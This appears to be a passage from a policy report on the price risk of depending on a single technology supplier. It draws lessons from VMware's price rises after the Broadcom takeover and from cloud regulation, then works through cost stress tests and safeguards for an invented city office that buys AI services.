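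AT&T had told Broadcom that leaving VMware would cost it $40 million to $50 million, or roughly $530 to $670 per virtual machine. The research firm Gartner estimated $300 to $3,000 per machine. AT&T could afford to leave, and with a bill eleven times as large, the move would probably have paid for itself quickly, but the company was short of time. Gartner expected a migration of 2,000 or more virtual machines to take 18 to 48 months, and AT&T went to court only days before its support was due to end.

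Most large customers gave in, at least for a while. By mid-2025, Broadcom said 87% of its 10,000 largest VMware customers had signed up for the main bundle. Its software business's operating margin had risen from 59% to 76% in a year. Some of those customers probably signed to give themselves time to leave, and Gartner later predicted that about a third of VMware workloads would move elsewhere by 2028. Even if Gartner is right, Broadcom will have collected the higher price for years.

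### What regulators and courts did about VMware

The European Commission approved Broadcom's takeover of VMware in July 2023, on a condition that protected a rival whose storage hardware has to work with VMware but did not limit what Broadcom could charge VMware's customers. CISPE, a trade association of European cloud companies, complained about price increases of ten times or more. The Commission questioned Broadcom in April 2024. In July 2025 CISPE asked the EU's General Court to annul the approval.

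Customers with a good contract got faster results. In June 2025 a court in The Hague ordered Broadcom to keep supporting Rijkswaterstaat for up to two years while the agency moved off Broadcom's software, with a penalty of €250,000 for each day it failed to comply. The order gave the agency time that AT&T had lacked.

### What regulators did about the cloud

Britain's inquiry into cloud services took nearly three years. According to the CMA's *Cloud services market investigation*, Ofcom opened its study in October 2022 and referred the market to the CMA a year later. On 31 July 2025 the CMA concluded that competition was not working well. It recommended considering AWS and Microsoft for "strategic market status", which would let the CMA set rules for how they treat customers.

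In *Actions on cloud and business software* (2026), published on 31 March, the CMA's board took a softer approach, accepting voluntary steps from AWS and Microsoft and opening no formal cloud investigation. British customers who switch no longer pay egress fees, even if they move only one service. They have 180 days to complete the move, up from 90 at AWS and 60 at Microsoft. Customers who use two clouds at once pay no more than cost for data transferred between them.

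Critics thought this was too little. Tech Policy Press stressed that the commitments were non-binding, although both companies agreed to write the new fee terms into customers' contracts, where customers can enforce them. The Stack quoted the Open Cloud Coalition, an industry group, urging swift action if the companies fell short. Stanciuc (2026), in *UK watchdog says AWS and Microsoft must do more*, covered the CMA's first progress check on 16 October. The fees were gone, but the CMA wanted logins and applications to work more easily across clouds and planned another review in spring 2027.

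The CMA took a firmer line on business software. It had found that Microsoft sometimes charged AWS and Google more for Microsoft software than it charged some of its own cloud customers. The CMA's *Proposed decision* (2026) would give Microsoft strategic market status for products that include Windows and Office. The CMA will also check whether customers can freely choose AI tools other than Microsoft's Copilot. Its final decision is due by 13 February 2027.

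The EU acted earlier and through legislation, the Data Act, which has applied since 12 September 2025. A customer can leave a cloud provider with no more than two months' notice, and the provider must normally complete the transfer within 30 days, or within seven months if it can show that this isn't feasible. Providers may charge for switching only what it costs them, and from 12 January 2027 they may not charge for it at all. They can still recover their costs when a customer uses two clouds side by side.

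In December 2026 the European Commission also designated AWS and Microsoft's Azure as "gatekeepers" under a separate law, the Digital Markets Act. Telecompaper's *Microsoft Azure, AWS to face extra EU competition checks* reports that they have six months to comply. The Commission found that proprietary features make it hard to switch, according to Data Governance Signal's *Commission designates AWS and Microsoft Azure as the first DMA gatekeepers*.

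The Data Act probably covers many AI services that run on a provider's computers. It would help an institution export its files and stored conversations, but the institution would still have to test the new model. It would not have helped VMware's customers much, because they ran the software on their own servers. None of the British or European measures limits the price itself.

### When prices fell and when they jumped

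| | Cloud storage, 2006–2016 | VMware, from 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Price | Down 80% | Up several-fold for many existing customers |
| Rivals | Google and Microsoft, cutting prices | Several, including open-source software |
| New customers | Arriving quickly | Few |
| Owner | The same throughout | Changed just before the rise |
| Leaving | Hard | Hard, often 18 months or more |

The difference between AWS's and VMware's pricing had more to do with the supply of new customers, who give a seller a reason to keep its price down. AWS was still attracting many of them, while VMware's market was mature. The difficulty of leaving doesn't explain the difference, since cloud customers hardly ever leave either. The number of rivals can't explain it alone, because VMware had competitors, and at least one offered a free product.

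VMware had been in that position for some time without raising its prices tenfold. That changed under its new owner, Broadcom, which had $61 billion to recover and valued the money more than the relationships VMware had built over decades. A change of strategy can have the same effect without a sale, as when Google capped universities' free storage.

The longer a customer takes to leave, the more a price rise costs it. If the price rises tenfold, a customer that needs three years to leave pays the equivalent of thirty years of its old bills in that time. A customer that needs seven months, as the Pentagon did with Claude, pays the equivalent of about six years.

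For now, the AI developers look more like AWS in its early years. Their market is growing fast, and although only a few strong companies compete in it, customers can usually leave faster than VMware's could. Leaving is harder when the AI is built into other software. A hospital that depends on an AI feature in its records system would have to replace the whole system to escape a price rise, and the company that sells the system may itself be sold.

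## What can an institution do to limit its exposure?

Many VMware customers worked out how long leaving would take only after the price went up. An institution that relies on AI can work this out in advance, using a list of its AI tasks and a few numbers for each.

### A stress test for a city office

The housing benefits office of Fenwick, an invented city, buys AI from one provider for four tasks. For each task, its manager lists the current cost, what it would cost to have staff do it, and how long it would take to move the work.

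| Task | Monthly AI bill | Monthly cost by hand | Months to switch provider | Months to resume by hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checking claims | $6,000 | $24,000 | 6 | 12 |
| Answering enquiries | $4,000 | $24,000 | 2 | 3 |
| Sorting mail | $1,000 | $8,000 | 1 | 1 |
| Drafting letters | $1,000 | $3,000 | 0 | 0 |

The bill is $144,000 a year. At two, five and ten times that, it would be $288,000, $720,000 and $1.44 million. Pylon and some of VMware's customers faced increases within this range.

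If only Fenwick's provider raises its price, the office pays the higher price until it has moved to another one:

extra cost = (m − 1) × monthly bill × months to move

Here m is the new price divided by the old price. The office has a $60,000 reserve, and a task fails the test if its extra cost alone would exceed that.

| Task | Price doubles | Price rises fivefold | Price rises tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
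| Checking claims | $36,000 | $144,000, fails | $324,000, fails |
| Answering enquiries | $8,000 | $32,000 | $72,000, fails |
| Sorting mail | $1,000 | $4,000 | $9,000 |
| Drafting letters | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Claims make up half of the bill but 80% of the extra cost, because they take so long to move.

Switching providers doesn't help if they all raise prices. If all prices doubled, AI would still be much cheaper than staff for all four tasks, so the office should keep it. But it would have to find another $144,000 a year, more than twice its reserve, and the city has probably already spent what it saved on wages. If prices rose fivefold, staff would be cheaper for checking claims, but the office would pay $288,000 extra during the year it would take to rebuild the team.

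The months are the hardest numbers to estimate. The office can improve its estimates by having staff process a week's claims without AI and running the same claims through a competitor's model.

### Price caps, notice and joint purchasing

A price cap limits m, and California State University's first ChatGPT contract included one for its renewal. A cap on the price per token gives less protection, because a new model may use more tokens for the same claim. Fenwick would do better to cap the price of each claim processed. The seller will probably want a minimum spend in return, which could leave the office overpaying if market prices fall.

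Advance notice of a price rise can protect an institution as much as a cap on the price. If the provider had to announce an increase six months ahead, the office could move its claims before the new price began and pay nothing extra. *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (Zava, 2026) similarly argues that when a provider withdraws a model, the buyer needs access to the replacement and time to test it, as well as notice of the date.

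Small buyers can get better terms by buying together, as the University of California's campuses did. The federal OneGov programme also signs multi-year agreements. Konkel (2026), in *(US)AI becomes GSA's first direct OneGov contract with a small business*, reports discounts that run until 30 September 2028. But a joint discount ends for everyone at once. Fenwick could buy OpenAI's models at half price under the federal agreement, but its bill would double if the discount ended in December 2028 and nothing replaced it.

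### Spending limits and cheaper models

A spending limit is easy to set and protects well against runaway use, but it is less useful against a price rise. With a hard limit of $6,000 a month on claims, a doubled price would stop the AI halfway through the month and leave half of the claims waiting. A hard limit therefore suits letters, which staff can write themselves, but for claims, a warning to someone who can approve more spending works better.

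An institution can lower its bill by routing easy work to cheaper models. In one version, a small model tries each question first and passes it to a larger one when its confidence in the answer is low. *Confidence-Driven Multi-Scale Model Selection for Cost-Efficient Inference* (2026) puts the cost of using GPT-4o alone at $0.928 per test run. Trying a Llama model with 70 billion parameters first cut that to $0.357, a saving of 62%. Starting with an 8-billion-parameter model saved only 30%, presumably because it passed more questions to GPT-4o.

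If Fenwick saved 62% on enquiries, a tenfold price rise would cost it about $28,000 extra instead of $72,000, and the task would pass. Claims of larger savings need more caution. The tenfold saving in *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* (2026) comes from a worked example, not from measurements of real traffic. *When LLM Routers Overpay* (2026) reports that existing routers chose the most expensive model more often as the user's budget grew, even when a cheaper one did as well. The office would also have to check a sample of the cheap model's work, since the harm of wrongly refusing a family's claim far outweighs the savings on tokens.

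### A second provider and a core of trained staff

Fenwick could run 5% of its claims through a second provider as well as the first. This would cost $300 a month in tokens, plus perhaps 20 days a year of an engineer's time at $600 a day, or $15,600 a year in total. If this cut the time to switch providers from six months to one, the extra cost after a fivefold price rise would fall from $144,000 to $24,000. After a tenfold rise it would be $54,000, still within the reserve. The Pentagon, which had no approved alternative, needed about seven months to switch.

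Trained staff protect the office even when every provider raises its price. Suppose it keeps a quarter of its old claims team, at a total of $6,000 a month, and these staff could train the rest of a new team in four months instead of twelve. After a fivefold price rise, the faster training would save $192,000. Keeping the staff costs $72,000 a year, so on price alone it is worthwhile only if the chance of such a rise is above 37.5% a year. Keeping them for that reason alone is a poor bet, much as it was for the support firm that replaced seven of its ten staff.

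Those officers can also catch the AI's mistakes, hear appeals and keep payments going during an outage, which may justify keeping them anyway. Having existing staff check one claim in ten by hand would cost less, about $2,400 a month, but may not give them enough practice to keep the skill.

### Renting a model or running one

An institution that downloads an open-weight model and runs it on its own machines is safe from a provider's price rises. Whether this saves money depends mostly on how busy the machines are. Pan, Chodnekar and colleagues (2025), in *A Cost-Benefit Analysis of On-Premise Large Language Model Deployment*, calculate

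months to break even = hardware cost ÷ (monthly API bill − monthly electricity)

In the cheapest example, a $2,000 graphics card runs EXAONE 4.0, a 32-billion-parameter model. At full capacity during working hours, the card produces about 127 million tokens a month. OpenAI would have charged about $900 for that many tokens from GPT-5, and the card's electricity costs $14, so the card pays for itself in just over two months.

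Pan and colleagues recommend this setup to small firms that use fewer than 10 million tokens a month, but such a firm would leave the card idle more than 90% of the time. Its GPT-5 bill would be $71 a month, so the card would take about three years to pay for itself. Prices have since fallen, and the same 10 million tokens cost $3.67 on GPT-6 Luna, less than the card's electricity.

*Private LLM Inference on Consumer Blackwell GPUs* (2026) gives a similar result for a card of the same type. In one comparison, someone using a million tokens a day would break even after 8,772 days, and the period shrinks in proportion as use grows. The table also includes Patil's comparison for Mixtral 8x7B, based on GPUs rented by the hour.

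| Comparison | When running the model yourself is cheaper | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| $2,000 card against GPT-5 (Pan and colleagues) | After 2.3 months at 127 million tokens a month, or about 3 years at 10 million | 2025 prices, no staff costs |
| The same card against GPT-6 Luna | After about 5 years at 127 million tokens a month, never at 10 million | Late 2026 prices, no staff costs |
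| $240,000 of GPUs running Kimi-K2 against GPT-5 (Pan and colleagues) | After 69 months at 507 million tokens a month | 2025 prices, no staff costs |
| Consumer card against a commercial API (*Private LLM Inference on Consumer Blackwell GPUs*) | After about 290 days at 30 million tokens a day, or 24 years at 1 million | January 2026 prices |
| Mixtral 8x7B against Claude Sonnet 4.6 (Patil) | Above about 1.5 to 2 requests a second | GPUs rented by the hour, API at list price |

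Two requests a second is about 170,000 a day, far more than a city benefits office receives.

Staff costs make self-hosting harder still for a small user. Half of an engineer's time would cost $75,000 a year, more than half of Fenwick's whole AI bill. These costs matter much less to large operators. *From Monolithic Blending to Agentic Orchestration* (2026) estimates that one large assistant would cost about $6 million a year through a commercial API and $200,000 on its operator's own hardware, before engineers' pay. With two engineers at $200,000 each, self-hosting would still cost a tenth as much as the API.

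Sharing GPUs can affect an institution's costs as much as owning them. In *Inference Economics of Enterprise Coding Agents* (2026), one developer's work cost $8,785 a month through Claude's API, $10,752 on four GPUs reserved for that developer, and $2,560 if others shared the GPUs.

Most of the savings in these comparisons come from using a cheaper model, which an institution can also rent. *Thomson* (2026) compares self-hosting the open-weight model GLM-5.2 with renting it from independent hosts, and self-hosting cost 19.7% less. Cutting Fenwick's entire bill by a fifth would save about $28,000 a year, which wouldn't pay for half an engineer. The office gets nearly as much protection as self-hosting would give by renting an open-weight model and changing hosts if the price goes up.

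Training a small model for one fixed procedure can cut costs further. *Compiling Agentic Workflows into LLM Weights* (2026) reports that this cost $50 to $80 to set up and cut the cost per token about 65-fold compared with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model ran on a GPU reserved at $2.50 an hour, however, which comes to about $1,825 a month regardless of use. That would cut Fenwick's $4,000 bill for enquiries by 54%, but the office would have to retrain the model when its rules changed.

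### Publicly funded models and computing

Some governments fund their own models. In September 2025 two Swiss universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre released Apertus, a model with up to 70 billion parameters, along with its training code and data. Anyone can run it, and no company can withdraw it. But it is much smaller than the leading open-weight models (Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 40 times as many parameters), and its users must still pay for machines and staff or find someone to host it.

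Public computing programmes mostly don't suit an institution such as a benefits office, which needs a service that is available every working day for years. The National AI Research Resource in the United States and the European Union's AI Factories give researchers and young companies time on large computers, usually for a project with an end date.

A public service shared by many towns would make more sense than a server in each one. Patil's cost of running Mixtral fell 79%, to $3.16 per million output tokens, when the load rose from one request a second to five. Five towns that each sent one request a second could save as much by sharing. The towns would still depend on a budget that a legislature can cut, and they'd have to accept whichever model the service offered.

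### Rules that require a way out

Since January 2025, *Regulation (EU) 2022/2554* (2022), known as the Digital Operational Resilience Act, has required banks in the European Union to plan how they would leave technology suppliers that support critical or important functions. Under Article 28(8), the plans must cover cases where the supplier fails, the quality declines or the contract ends. Banks must test the plans and identify another supplier or a way to bring the work in-house. The article doesn't mention price, but a bank with a working plan could also use it to leave a supplier that becomes too expensive. Banks rarely publish these plans, so outsiders can't tell how many would work.

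The American government has drafted some exit terms for its AI contracts. The March draft of a standard clause, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), required sellers to let agencies export their data and conversations in open formats. Sellers also had to make a reasonable effort to offer a model's successor alongside it for 30 days before withdrawing the older model, or 15 days for a minor version. The June draft added a requirement that sellers give 30 days' notice before discontinuing or replacing a model, according to *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* (Letson, Fuentes and Delmare, 2026).

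Contractors objected that they couldn't make promises on behalf of model developers. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement's *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) explain that most contractors use or integrate models they don't own and can't force the developers to cooperate. Palantir asked GSA to withdraw the rule. Nvidia argued that it would shut out publishers of open models, who may have no relationship with the government, as Will (2026) reported in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*. Nvidia profits when more people run their own models, but its objection was reasonable, because a clause meant partly to prevent lock-in would have removed one of the ways to escape it.

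GSA issued its final AI contract clause at the end of September and made it mandatory for new contracts from 19 October. The clause's obligations now extend only to subcontractors that handle government data, according to *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026). Publishers of fully open models, who release their training data and code, are also exempt from the requirements on foreign control, but publishers of open-weight models are not. The clause overrides any conflicting terms of service, according to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*.

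Zava recommends that private buyers copy the clause's combination of notice, access to the successor and the right to run their own tests, though few have the government's bargaining power. The March draft didn't limit the price, and these accounts of the later versions don't mention a limit. Thirty days would be enough for Fenwick to move its mail sorting, but not its claims.

### When to take the discount and not worry

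Safeguards aren't worth buying for every task. If mail sorting became ten times as expensive, Fenwick would lose $9,000 before it could switch. Even if the chance of that were 10% a year, the expected loss would be $900, less than the cost of two days of an engineer's time. Safeguards are even less worthwhile for letters, where AI saves $2,000 a month and staff can go back to writing them the same day. If investors are covering part of the cost of the AI service, the office benefits every month, and waiting for prices to settle would mean losing $24,000 a year in savings on letters.

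Safeguards can also go out of date. The GPUs that need 69 months to pay for themselves would have to compete with several generations of cheaper models during that time.

The argument holds only while staff can easily take the work back. Fenwick's letters pass the test because staff still have their templates and know the rules. If the office later lets the AI send letters straight from the claims system and deletes the templates, going back could take months. The manager should run the test again before retiring an old system or leaving an experienced officer's post empty.
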